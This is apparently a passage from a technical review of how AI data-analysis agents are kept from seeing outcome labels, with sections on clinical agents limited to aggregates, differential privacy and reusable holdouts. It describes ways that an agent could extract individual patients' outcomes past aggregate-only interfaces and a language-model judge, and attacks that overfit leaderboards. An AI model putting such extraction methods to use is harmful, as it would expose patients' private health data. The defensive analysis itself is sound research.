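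| Method triangulation | Stay significant with two other kinds of correlation | A result that depends on one formula |
| Construct validity | Correlate with the outcome no more strongly than 0.85 | A disguised copy of the outcome |
| Causal robustness | Survive adjustment for demographics and earlier biomarkers | An association due to age, sex or a known biomarker |
| Construct independence | Contain no parts that closely track the outcome | A proxy, or a composite built from one |
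| Interval consistency | Have the same sign as the midpoint of its bootstrap interval | Numerical instability |
| Discriminative power | Separate cases with an AUROC of at least 0.55 | An association too weak to be useful |

A candidate that passes at least 70% of the applicable checks, including replication, permutation, bootstrap and interval consistency, gets the top label. One that passes 40 to 70% gets a conditional label. A candidate that fails construct validity, construct independence or interval consistency is rejected automatically. The earlier version of the paper calls the top group "validated", and the later version calls it "screened", which is more accurate. Kim and colleagues did not preregister any of the checks. They describe them as a structured audit after the fact and note that several reuse the same data.

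The battery does not account for the search that produced each candidate. Its permutation check shuffles the labels and recomputes the correlation for one feature, as if that feature had been chosen in advance. A stricter version would run the whole system, agents included, on shuffled labels and count how many candidates reach the top group when nothing is related to the outcome. One DWB run took about 8.3 hours and cost an estimated $3.91 in model fees, so twenty runs on shuffled labels would cost about $80 and occupy one machine for a week.

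### The squared glucose feature

On WEAR-ME, one of the candidates was glucose_sq, the square of a glucose measurement. The outcome, HOMA-IR, is calculated by multiplying glucose by insulin, so this feature is derived from one factor of the outcome. It passed ten of the eleven checks because most of them test whether an association is real and stable, and glucose has a real and stable association with a formula that contains it.

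Kim and colleagues saw how much such features can distort a result when they switched off both the debate between agents and the overlap analysis in a preliminary ablation. The features raised the cross-validated R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, to 0.963, compared with 0.389 for the full system. Squared glucose alone probably could not have reached 0.963, because people differ much more in fasting insulin than in fasting glucose. A feature built from insulin may also have got through.

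In the full system, the Critic's overlap analysis caught glucose_sq. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so the Spearman correlation between glucose and its square is exactly 1. Comparing the feature only with HOMA-IR might have missed it. The feature failed just one check, apparently construct independence. If so, it passed the construct-validity check, and its correlation with HOMA-IR was no stronger than 0.85. This fits poorly with the paper's statement that such transformations typically correlate with the target above 0.95.

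Label isolation could not have prevented the error, because an agent can square the glucose column without seeing any HOMA-IR values. It only needs to know the column's name and that glucose is related to insulin resistance. The runner then returns a strong and accurate correlation, and an agent that picks features by their correlation will keep the squared glucose feature.

The rule that removes proxies at loading should have prevented this, since the paper gives fasting glucose as an example of an excluded variable. But the system squared a glucose measurement, so one was evidently still available. Perhaps the loading program removed glucose from the list of candidates but left it in the table the system uses to build new ones.

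The 0.85 threshold can also miss leaks. If an agent adds glucose to an unrelated feature with the same spread, the sum correlates with glucose at only about 0.7 and passes. The construct-independence check, which examines a feature's parts, might still catch it. A provenance rule like LeakBench's would reject any feature built from a forbidden column, however weak the correlation.

Removing only the debate between agents raised R² on WEAR-ME from 0.389 to 0.407 and left it unchanged on DWB. Most of the jump to 0.963 therefore probably came from removing the overlap analysis, although the ablation table has no row for removing that analysis alone.

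A second rejection depended more on judgement. The Critic rejected the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol even though it had passed ten checks and its correlation with HOMA-IR, 0.562, was well under the threshold. The earlier version of the paper calls the ratio nearly tautological. The later version gives the correlation as 0.542, says the ratio is not part of the HOMA-IR formula, and attributes the rejection to overlap with a known clinical index. HDL cholesterol alone stayed in the top group in both versions.

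### What the agents still learn about the outcomes

CoDaS appears to protect individual scores well, at least on DWB, where about 200 correlations cannot determine 7,497 unknown scores. GLOBEM has more features than records, so an agent that can read the feature table might be able to work out the students' ranks from exact correlations for every feature. Returning only the direction and p-value range of each correlation makes this much harder.

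The agents' choices still depend on the outcomes in aggregate. After the first round, the agents have information on which kinds of features worked and can propose more of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction covers only the tests within a round, not their dependence on earlier rounds. The decision to stop also depends on the outcomes, because it is based on which candidates keep passing.

In an ablation without the extra rounds, R² fell only from 0.228 to 0.217 on DWB and from 0.389 to 0.387 on WEAR-ME. On GLOBEM, the number of candidates that passed the battery fell from 48 to 4 (these are intermediate counts, so they differ from the final lists). Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated exploration is critical for extracting signal from noisy data. But it would also produce more passing candidates if there were little signal to find, and GLOBEM is the dataset where prediction was close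 to chance. A run on shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations.

On GLOBEM, the Scout agent also chose the outcome. It picked the PHQ-4 because 65% of the records had a score, more than for the BDI-II. Kim and colleagues warn that this choice could make the results overly optimistic. The problem is fairly mild because the Scout used the number of scores and not their values. Choosing the questionnaire with the stronger correlations would have been much worse. For the other two datasets, the researchers fixed the outcomes, the PHQ-8 and HOMA-IR, before running the system, although they did not register the choice publicly.

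Kim and colleagues also state that they did not blind the analytical pipeline, because no humans took part in the discovery phase. This treats blinding as protection only against human bias, but the experiments with Claude and Codex in the previous section suggest that agents need blinding too. In a blind analysis like those in particle physics, the CoDaS agents would have to choose the features and tests before seeing any real result.

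The infrastructure code is not public, so it is hard to judge from outside how strictly the system enforces label isolation. The paper's runtime comparison lists CoDaS as using code generation guided by a language model. If some of that code runs in the process that holds the labels, the isolation depends on what the code can print or save. Kim describes the safeguard more loosely than the paper does, saying that leakage controls keep labels "separate from feature construction". This description would be true even if other agents, such as the Critic, could read the labels. A noninterference test, which changes only the hidden labels and looks for unauthorised changes in what the agents see, could settle the question.

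The paper also cannot show how much label isolation improves the findings, because no ablation removes it. The ablations remove the debate, the extra rounds, the literature search, the Scout, a reinvestigation step or the validation procedure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of individual safeguards. In a separate comparison, fifteen experts reviewed reports from CoDaS and three other AI systems. They flagged 3 problems in the CoDaS reports and 51 in the others. One of the other systems presented triglycerides as the top predictor of metabolic syndrome, although triglycerides are part of that syndrome's definition. Label isolation would not have caught this proxy either.

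### How strong the findings are

CoDaS kept 41 candidates for mental health and 25 for insulin resistance. The leading candidates on DWB were sleep-duration variability (0.252) and night-time use of social apps (0.246). Demographics alone explained 18.8% of the variation in PHQ-8 scores, and adding the top five biomarkers raised this to 22.8%.

Selection explains little of the DWB result. Among 197 unrelated features in 7,497 people, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.03. Picking the best five using everyone's data would add only around 0.004 to R², while the reported gain was 0.040. Four rounds of composite features would raise these figures somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain a correlation of 0.25. Here the size of the dataset protects against selection effects better than hiding the rows does, but it does not protect against confounding. Poor health or shift work,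 for example, could still cause both irregular sleep and depression.

On WEAR-ME, the main wearable finding was an index that divides a person's step count by their resting heart rate. Its correlation with HOMA-IR was −0.374, so people who walked more and had lower resting heart rates tended to be less insulin resistant. That correlation is far stronger than chance would produce in 1,078 people. But demographics alone gave an R² of 0.260, and wearable features added only 0.021, so demographics already captured much of what the index measures.

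The GLOBEM findings are much weaker. With 5,508 unrelated features and 704 records, the largest correlation arising by chance would typically be about 0.14. Many GLOBEM features overlap, which lowers this figure a little, but even 1,000 independent features would give about 0.13. The two leading candidates in the earlier version of the paper were about as strong, with correlations of 0.126 for variability in the time of falling asleep and −0.145 for a measure of the timing of incoming evening calls.

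The evening-call candidate then failed on held-out data. Its correlation changed sign, from −0.145 in the discovery data to 0.435 in the confirmation group. The earlier version of the paper nevertheless lists it as validated, with eight of eleven checks passed. The paper's rule requires a validated candidate to pass the replication check, so either that check did not account for the direction of the correlation, or the label did not follow the rule. The later version marks the candidate as unstable and no longer counts it among those that passed.

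The sleep-timing candidate passed only four checks, and the later version calls it exploratory. Kim and colleagues had pointed to it, along with sleep-duration variability on DWB, as a sign that irregular body rhythms matter in both groups. They present this as suggestive, since the features, questionnaires and populations all differ. The sleep-timing correlation adds little support, because a search through noise could easily have produced it. The earlier version says the small number of GLOBEM candidates confirms that the pipeline does not manufacture signals from noisy data, while the later version says that it "does not rule out false-positive associations".

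On GLOBEM, a model that used all the candidates that had passed predicted close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.535. In the ablation table, a model that combined demographics with the top five features reached 0.694, compared with 0.588 for demographics alone. Feature selection could account for much of this gain. If someone picked the best five of 5,508 noise features using all the records, those five alone would score roughly 0.65 in cross-validation.

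In the later version, twelve clinicians also rated the candidates, and their ratings give some independent support to the system's ranking. Their validity ratings correlated at 0.67 with the system's confidence labels and were lowest for the evening-call candidate. They rated the candidates lower on usefulness, with averages of 2.37 for added clinical value and 2.34 for confidence to act on the finding, compared with 3.69 for validity.

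Kim and colleagues also tested two of the checks, causal robustness and subgroup consistency, on held-out participants. They randomly split DWB and WEAR-ME 70/30 ten times, applied the checks to the larger part and examined the surviving features in the smaller one. The share of features with a significant correlation in the smaller part rose by 3.8 percentage points on DWB and 11.7 on WEAR-ME. The share whose correlation had the same direction in men and women rose by 6.1 and 8.9 points, respectively. Dropping the same number of features at random brought no comparable gain. The share that survived adjustment for demographics rose even more, but the causal-robustness check selects for nearly the same thing. Prediction hardly changed, with R² rising by 0.002 on DWB and falling by 0.007 on WEAR-ME.

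These results show that the two checks select features that hold up better in other members of the same cohort. They do not test the agents' choices over several rounds, because the researchers applied the checks once to an existing set of features. The size of that set is unclear. The earlier version of the paper gives 153 features for DWB and 15 for WEAR-ME, while the later version gives 197 and 71 but reports identical results. The later version's text also still mentions 15 features for WEAR-ME. No candidate has yet held up in a second cohort with the same outcome measure. Kim and colleagues say the next step is a new depression cohort with PHQ-8 scores.

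## Clinical agents that receive only aggregates

CoDaS hides outcome labels mainly to protect its findings from target-informed choices. Several clinical systems restrict what a language model sees to protect patients' privacy, and some hide more than CoDaS does. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that writes bedside checklists. AgentScore's language model receives only a description of the dataset and summary statistics, without any individual patient's features or outcomes.

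### How AgentScore builds a checklist

A checklist of this kind is a short list of yes-or-no rules worth one point each, and a patient who scores enough points counts as high-risk. One of AgentScore's checklists predicts which intensive-care patients will need drugs to raise their blood pressure. It gives one point each for being on a ventilator, a heart rate at least 1.5 times mean blood pressure, blood urea nitrogen of at least 25 mg/dL, and a white cell count in the top quarter. Patients with two or more points count as high-risk.

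The hard part is finding the rules. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate that 50 variables yield about 7.6 trillion possible rules once ratios, time trends and combinations are allowed. Testing them all at a tenth of a second each would take 24,000 years, so the language model narrows the search using its medical knowledge.

In the main experiments, a fifth of the patients are set apart as a test group that no step of the search can touch. The rest form a construction set and a smaller validation set. The search then runs as follows:

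1. A language model receives the task description, the variable names and, optionally, summaries such as quantiles. It proposes one to three rules in a fixed format.
2. A program rejects malformed rules and rules with unknown variables. It then loads the patient data and computes each remaining rule's AUROC and its overlap with the rules already accepted.
3. The rule survives if its AUROC is at least 0.60 and the overlap is not too large.
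4. Another language model reads the rule and some feature summaries and answers whether the rule is clinically plausible. It can reject rules but not change them.
5. After up to 100 rounds of proposals, a third language model receives the surviving rules with their AUROCs and picks up to six. The program scores this checklist and returns the results, and the model adds or drops rules over a fixed number of steps. The program keeps the version that does best on the validation set.
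6. The program chooses the number of points that counts as high-risk. It maximises Youden's J, which is the share of patients with the outcome whom the checklist flags, minus the share of the others whom it flags.

An AUROC of 0.60 is a low threshold. A rule that holds for 50% of the patients who died and 30% of the survivors just reaches it, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares. The program measures the overlap between two rules by dividing the number of patients with the outcome who satisfy both by the number who satisfy at least one. The paper gives the overlap limit as 0.9 in one place and 0.95 in another. It is also inconsistent about whether rules are selected using the construction or the validation patients.

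Computing either number requires the outcomes, so the choice of rules is target-informed even though no model reads an outcome. But AgentScore blocks the equation-solving attack from the wristband study, because its models don't have any patient's feature values unless they get them some other way.

### Predictive results

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on six tasks from MIMIC-IV and two from eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. The tasks include predicting death, long stays and kidney injury. They used GPT-5 as the language model.

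| Method | What it produces | Mean AUROC, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A sequence of branching questions | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum with decimal weights | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | A score of up to 100 points | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | A checklist of up to six rules | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | A short score with whole-number weights | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | A short score with whole-number weights | 0.66 |
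| Logistic regression with rounded weights, six variants | A short score with whole-number weights | 0.60–0.65 |
| Optimal Checklists | A checklist of up to six rules | 0.62 |

AgentScore performs nearly as well as the more flexible methods at the top of the table, which are harder to use at a bedside. It beats the simpler methods on average, but at least one of FasterRisk, RiskSLIM and Optimal Checklists did better on five of the eight tasks. The comparison also limited FasterRisk and RiskSLIM to weights of −1, 0 and 1, which makes their scores more like checklists but removes some of their usual flexibility.

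Removing the feedback shows roughly how much the returned statistics contribute. When a single language model wrote the checklist from medical knowledge alone, without any tools or evaluation, the mean AUROC fell to 0.59, only a little better than chance. Most of AgentScore's performance came from aggregate information about the outcomes.

AgentScore also beat existing clinical scores on patients from other hospitals and countries. A score for predicting death in intensive care, learned at one hospital and tested at another, outperformed two standard severity scores, SOFA and SAPS-I. Its AUROC was 0.738, compared with 0.759 for Optimal Checklists. A cystic fibrosis checklist, learned on British patients and tested on Canadian ones, beat the usual lung-transplant criteria with a modest AUROC of 0.601.

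The kidney-injury task has a possible leak that hiding the records cannot prevent. One of AgentScore's checklists for it gives a point for a high creatinine level, and doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine. The paper lists hospital admission as the prediction's starting point, yet the features include laboratory results from up to 245 hours afterwards. The checklist may therefore partly detect injuries that have already happened. The plausibility check would not catch this, because high creatinine is a plausible sign of kidney injury. A provenance check like LeakBench's could catch it if somebody had recorded when each value became available. All the methods in the table used the same data, so the comparison between them is still fair.

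### The privacy audit

To find out what the aggregates reveal about individuals, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues ran a membership-inference audit, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. They built pairs of evaluation datasets that were identical except that one contained the target patient and the other had a donor patient in the same place. A program without a language model then imitated AgentScore's rule selection on both datasets.

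The attacker was a logistic regression trained on the results of many such runs to tell which ones included the target. The researchers tested it on target patients who were not in its training data. One version received the transcript (the history of tool calls and results), another received only the final checklist, and the strongest received both. The table gives averages over the eight tasks, with the share of targets the attacker detected when false alarms were limited to 1% of runs without the target.

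| What the attacker saw | AUROC | Targets detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.501 | 1.6% |
| Final checklist | 0.507 | 4.8% |
| Both | 0.509 | 5.5% |

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, so all three attackers were close to chance. The last column is slightly less reassuring, because guessing would detect 1% of targets and the strongest attacker detected 5.5%. AUROC can hide a small group of patients who are easy to detect, because it averages over all false-alarm rates. The paper gives no margin of error for the 5.5%, so the difference from 1% could also be noise.

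Low leakage is to be expected with this many patients. The smallest of the eight datasets has 8,245 people with lung cancer. About 1,300 of them are in the validation set, and about 590 of those had the outcome (a stay of more than five days). Swapping one patient changes a rule's AUROC by less than 0.002. The same interface would leak much more on a dataset of 100 people.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues state that the result is not a formal privacy guarantee and doesn't rule out stronger attacks. The audit replaced the language model with a program that chose rules for their predictive value, but a model, or someone instructing it, could choose a rule to single out one patient. Suppose that only one patient in the lung-cancer validation set has a sodium level between 160 and 162. The rule "sodium between 160 and 162" would have an AUROC of about 0.5008 if that patient had a long stay and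 0.4993 if not. AgentScore would discard this rule as far too weak, but the outcome would still leak if the model received the exact scores of discarded rules.

### Why a minimum group size matters

A runner can prevent that leak by refusing to report on groups below a certain size. *Query, Don't Train* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum at two. Its system predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, without training a model. A language model receives one patient's record and the names of the database columns, then writes database queries to find out what happened to similar patients. In the paper's example, the patient had spent eight days in hospital and was taking 37 medications. No patient matched exactly, so the language model widened the ranges, found 160 similar patients who had not been readmitted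 and 140 who had, and predicted no readmission.

On samples of 2,000 patients, the system reached an F1 score of 0.70. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who were readmitted with the share of readmitted patients whom the system flagged. TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads the individual training records, scored 0.69, and the system's language model without database access scored 0.52. The standard deviation was about 0.05, so the system and TabPFN are effectively tied. As with AgentScore, aggregates supplied most of the useful information about outcomes.

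Two is too small a minimum for yes-or-no outcomes. Code readmission as 1 and no readmission as 0, and suppose the database returns the mean for two patients:

- A mean of 1 reveals that both were readmitted.
- A mean of 0 reveals that neither was.
- A mean of 0.5 reveals that one of them was, so anyone who knows one patient's outcome also knows the other's.

About 12% of the patients in this study were readmitted. At that rate, 79% of random pairs have a mean outcome of exactly 0 or 1, which reveals both patients' outcomes. The mean also reveals every outcome in 28% of random groups of ten, but in only about one in 600 groups of fifty. The risk is probably higher in practice, because a model looking for similar patients will tend to find groups whose outcomes agree.

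A minimum group size of k, which privacy researchers call k-anonymity, is therefore not enough on its own. They pair it with ℓ-diversity, which requires varied values within the group. *PrivMeSA* (Pellicer et al., 2026) uses both to restrict the evidence in a clinical report generator. For readmission, ℓ-diversity would require withholding any mean of 0 or 1. But if the mean is withheld for a group that is clearly large enough, the model can infer that everyone in it had the same outcome, which at a 12% readmission rate was almost certainly no readmission.

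Subtracting one aggregate from another can get around both rules. If 140 of 300 patients were readmitted, and a second query that excludes one patient returns 139 of 299, the two results reveal that this patient was readmitted, even though both groups are large and varied. *Agents That Know Too Much* calls this the classic reason for regulating the release of aggregates, because statistics that each comply with a policy can together expose one person.

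### A language-model judge or a fixed interface

*Query, Don't Train* uses another language model, a judge, to guard against such queries. Before the database runs a query, the judge checks it against rules that forbid queries on small groups and limit repeated or overlapping ones. This approach is flexible because the predicting model can write any query, and the judge can recognise suspicious patterns that no programmer listed in advance.

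But a judge that reads only the query cannot determine how many patients the query will match. A search for people over 90 who spent 14 days in hospital could return 400 patients or one. A program can run the query, count the matching patients, and withhold the answer if there are too few. Language models also make mistakes with such rules. *Agents That Know Too Much* cites benchmarks in which even strong models handled conflicting permissions poorly, and recommends enforcing rules through infrastructure that does not depend on a model behaving correctly.

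The paper's own example run may contain a failure. After the model widened its search, the database returned something labelled "data_samples", which sounds more like patient records than an average, though the label alone isn't enough to tell. Stoisser and colleagues describe their two-patient rule as limited protection that is vulnerable to inference attacks, and write that a working system would use a firewall.

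AgentScore relies on a fixed interface. None of its functions returns a patient's record, so no wording of a request can obtain one, and a programmer can test every function. The protection is still only as good as the functions. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui, Emami and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that answers people's questions about their own continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that records blood glucose every few minutes. The language model picks functions from a list, a program on the user's device runs them, and only the results go back to the model. The best models returned the correct value for 94% of the questions built from templates and 88% of those based on real users' questions.

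The results include averages, such as the share of time that glucose stayed in the healthy range. They also include the lowest and highest readings, which are individual measurements, and the times of sudden rises. In one example, the model receives a report that glucose began to rise at 9:37 on a particular morning and climbed 30.6 mg/dL in 15 minutes. If the functions accept five-minute windows, each average is a single reading, and 288 requests would reproduce a whole day. Requiring a minimum number of readings per request would help, but all the readings come from one person, so even a true average describes that person's health. Cui and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test how much of the data a model could reconstruct.

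A stricter option is to return no results to the model. In *Reliable Curation of EHR Dataset via Large Language Models under Environmental Constraints* (2025), the language model receives only table and column names and writes a query, which runs inside the hospital's systems. This works when a researcher wants a table of patients. AgentScore could not work this way, because its models need feedback on which rules predicted the outcome.

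### Privacy and valid inference

Privacy means that outsiders learn little about any individual in the data, while valid inference means that a finding holds for people outside the data. A study can have either without the other. For example, if researchers fix a single test in advance and then publish every patient's record, the test is valid but the patients have no privacy.

The reverse case is more relevant to agents. Suppose AgentScore searched a dataset of 100 patients, 20 of whom died, in which every feature was random noise, and the program replied only "pass" or "fail" to each rule. One patient's record would change only the borderline answers, so the replies would reveal very little about anyone. Chance findings would still get through, as in the wristband study. If each rule held for about half the patients, around 15 of 300 proposed rules would pass, and a checklist of any six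 of those would have an AUROC of about 0.8 in these 100 patients and 0.5 in new ones.

The datasets in the AgentScore experiments are large enough that noise rules would almost never pass. The reported AUROCs are also reliable estimates for similar patients because they come from held-out test patients. This would be true even if the model had read every training record, so hiding those records protects privacy but isn't needed to make the estimates reliable.

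Differential privacy is a formal definition that connects the two aims. A randomized procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if changing one person's record never makes any answer, or set of answers, more than e^ε times as likely. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms could detect at most about 1.1% of targets by any method. AgentScore's audit cannot give this kind of guarantee. Exact statistics never satisfy the definition, because changing one record can turn a certain answer into an impossible one.

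The usual remedy is to add random noise. For the mean of a yes-or-no outcome over n people, one record can change the answer by at most 1/n, and noise with an average size of 1/(nε) is enough to mask that change. With ε = 0.1, the noise averages 5 for a group of two, which makes the answer useless. For a group of 10,000 it averages 0.001, which barely affects the answer. The noise therefore protects small groups without a separate rule about their size.

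The same property limits chance findings. If an agent sees only differentially private answers, removing any one patient's record barely changes the probability that it chooses a particular feature. Each patient is therefore almost like a new patient for testing that feature, so the feature cannot look much better in the dataset than it would in new people. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a rule's accuracy, the average exaggeration is at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 when ε is 0.1.

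That ε has to cover everything the agent receives. In the simplest accounting the values add up, so ten answers with ε = 0.1 each have a total of 1, where this bound is too loose to be useful. Sharper bounds allow more questions, but *Agents That Know Too Much* lists accounting for privacy over a whole session of agent queries as an open problem. Noise can also change medical decisions. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) adds a formal privacy layer to clinical agents' calls to outside services. With ε = 0.1, this protection put patients in the wrong risk class 7.3% of the time under the best mechanism and 19.2% under another.

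## How much a returned score lets an agent overfit

A runner can also limit overfitting without adding noise, by returning fewer or coarser scores. Suppose an agent proposes a model, the runner scores it on a holdout set, and the agent uses the score to design the next model. If the agent never sees the holdout data, its choices can depend on that data only through the transcript of returned scores, so a short transcript leaves little room for overfitting.

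### Counting the possible transcripts

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument precise. A model's holdout score is its average over n cases, each scored between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Its true score is the average it would get over the whole population. For a single model fixed before anyone opens the holdout set, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the probability that the two scores differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

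An adaptive agent could end up with many different models. But for given training data and random seeds, the runner's replies determine everything the agent does. A researcher could therefore feed it every possible transcript in turn, without opening the holdout set, and write down the model it reaches each time. If there are M possible transcripts, the list has at most M models, and the real run must end with one of them. The probability that any of their holdout scores is off by more than ε is at most M times the probability for one model (a union bound). Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable risk of failure, and solving for ε gives the bound:

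ε = √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

This works like Bonferroni's correction, except that it counts every model the agent could have reached, including those it never tested. The table gives the bound for 10,000 holdout cases and δ = 0.05.

| What the runner returns | Possible transcripts | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed model) | 1 | 0.014 |
| 100 yes-or-no answers, at most 10 of them yes | 2 × 10^13 | 0.041 |
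| 100 yes-or-no answers | 10^30 | 0.060 |
| 10 scores of four decimal digits | 10^40 | 0.069 |
| 100 scores of two decimal digits | 10^200 | 0.152 |
| 100 scores of four decimal digits | 10^400 | 0.215 |

After 100 four-digit scores, a model with a holdout accuracy of 0.80 could have a true accuracy as low as 0.585. After 100 yes-or-no answers with at most ten yeses, the lower limit is about 0.76. Limiting the yeses helps because it greatly reduces the number of possible answer sequences. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of holdout cases. With only 100 cases, every figure in the last column is ten times as large, and the last two exceed 1, so they place no limit on overfitting.

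The bound depends on four assumptions:

- The holdout cases are an independent random sample from the population of interest, and nothing the agent knew beforehand depends on them.
- The metric is an average of per-case scores between 0 and 1. Accuracy qualifies, but correlations and AUROC need inequalities of their own.
- The researchers fix the number of queries, the number of digits and any limit on yeses before the first query. Raising the limit because the search is going well breaks this condition.
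- The agent learns about the holdout only from the transcript. An error message or a shared file that reveals something about the labels invalidates the count.

The same reasoning covers significance tests. If a test has a false-positive rate of β for a hypothesis fixed in advance, the rate is at most M times β for a hypothesis chosen after seeing one of M possible transcripts. After 100 yes-or-no answers with at most ten yeses, keeping the overall false-positive rate to 0.05 requires a p-value threshold of about 3 × 10^−15. Dwork and colleagues base a procedure called SparseValidate on this argument. It answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, but limits the total number of questions and the number of times it can give the rarer answer.

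These figures are upper limits, and real overfitting is often much smaller. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review the evidence in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. When researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, models were less accurate on them, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting. Small datasets are easier to overfit, as the noise features in the wristband study showed.

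### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a runner, Thresholdout, that can answer many adaptive questions from one holdout set. The agent has full access to a separate training set. The runner returns information from the holdout set only when a result on the training set turns out to be misleading:

1. The agent submits a function that gives every case a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a model classifies it correctly.
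2. The runner averages the function over the training set and over the holdout set.
3. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.01, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, the runner returns the training average. The agent could have computed this number itself, so it learns only that the two averages are close.
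5. If the difference is above the threshold, the runner returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the runner stops answering.

An agent can therefore ask a great many questions if its findings mostly hold up, but it soon runs out if it keeps overfitting. The procedure is differentially private with respect to the holdout set, and Dwork and colleagues use this property to prove that its answers stay accurate. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout cases, provided the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of the number of holdout cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this quadratic limit and proposes an alternative procedure.

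For most scientific datasets, the constants in the theorem are a bigger problem than the quadratic limit. Suppose an agent asks 100 questions, the budget allows ten overfitting ones, and every answer must be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence. The main theorem then requires about 55 million holdout cases. If the runner confirms at least 90 results and returns a two-digit correction for each of the others, counting transcripts gives a bound of 0.063 for the final model with only 10,000 cases. Thresholdout may work well in practice on smaller datasets, but its formal guarantee does not cover them.

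Thresholdout hides less than label isolation does, because the agent may read every training label, but it still keeps the holdout results reliable. To hide the training labels too, a system could use the same procedure and have the runner compute both averages.

### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because entrants can submit many models and see each one's score on a public leaderboard. Organisers usually respond by showing fewer digits or limiting how often people may submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule with a mathematical guarantee. The organiser scores each new model on the holdout set and compares the result with the best score published so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the organiser rounds it and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best score again.

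The rule keeps the transcript short because the published score can improve only a limited number of times. Suppose the metric is an error rate, and both the margin and the rounding step are 0.05. The published error can then fall at most 20 times between 1 and 0, however many models are submitted. For each level, the transcript shows only which submission reached it first, if any did. With 10,000 holdout cases, the bound is about 0.084 for 1,000 submissions and 0.097 for 10,000. Publishing a two-digit score for every submission would raise the bound for 1,000 submissions to 0.48.

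The drawback is that the agent can't see small improvements. Two changes that each reduce the error by 0.03 would both look like failures if the agent tried them separately, even though together they would exceed the margin.

The guarantee also assumes a single running best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers a participant with several accounts, each with its own Ladder, and finds that the holdout set required for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Running twenty copies of an agent in parallel, or restarting one after each failure, can easily create the same situation. All the copies working on a question should therefore share one running best and one query budget.

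The choice of metric also affects how much an agent can overfit. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that precisely reported log-loss scores can reveal hidden labels.

### Scores on several criteria

The Ladder works well for one score, but benchmarks often report several, and users may weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* why this makes overfitting easier. Suppose three models are submitted in order, with error rates on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). If the tasks count equally, the third model's average error of 0.5 is worse than the second's 0.4, so a Ladder would publish nothing new. But the third model has the lowest error so far on the second task, so a leaderboard that also serves users who care only about that task has to reveal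 that model's score.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test set must be to track the best score accurately under every possible weighting of the criteria, even when a developer tries to overfit. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k, as it would if the leaderboard answered every query. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. Publishing only the name of an approximately best model does not avoid the √k growth.

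The proposed Frontier Ladder keeps a model's scores only if they would improve the best result by a margin under at least one allowed weighting of the criteria. It adds noise to its decisions and to the scores it keeps. With few criteria, it rarely keeps scores, so the transcript stays short.

To test for this problem on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on a leaderboard using stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They picked two models and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns every question to one of the two models. The attacker kept the routers that the leaderboard reported as improvements and combined them by majority vote. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner, meaning a combined router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. With a single score, the leaderboard revealed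 a router's score only if it set a new record. With task scores, it revealed a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, single score | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
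| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No combined router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The single-score leaderboard still often produced false winners, partly because it had no minimum winning margin. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a percentage point cut the false-winner rate from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins reduce the rate further but can also hide real improvements.

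This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But it shows a trade-off for research systems that report several checks. If CoDaS returns a separate verdict on each of its eleven checks, each candidate can receive any of up to 2,048 different replies, compared with three if the agents saw only the final label. LeakBench also reports its checks separately, which gives an agent more detail to overfit to.

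### An explorer and a reproducer

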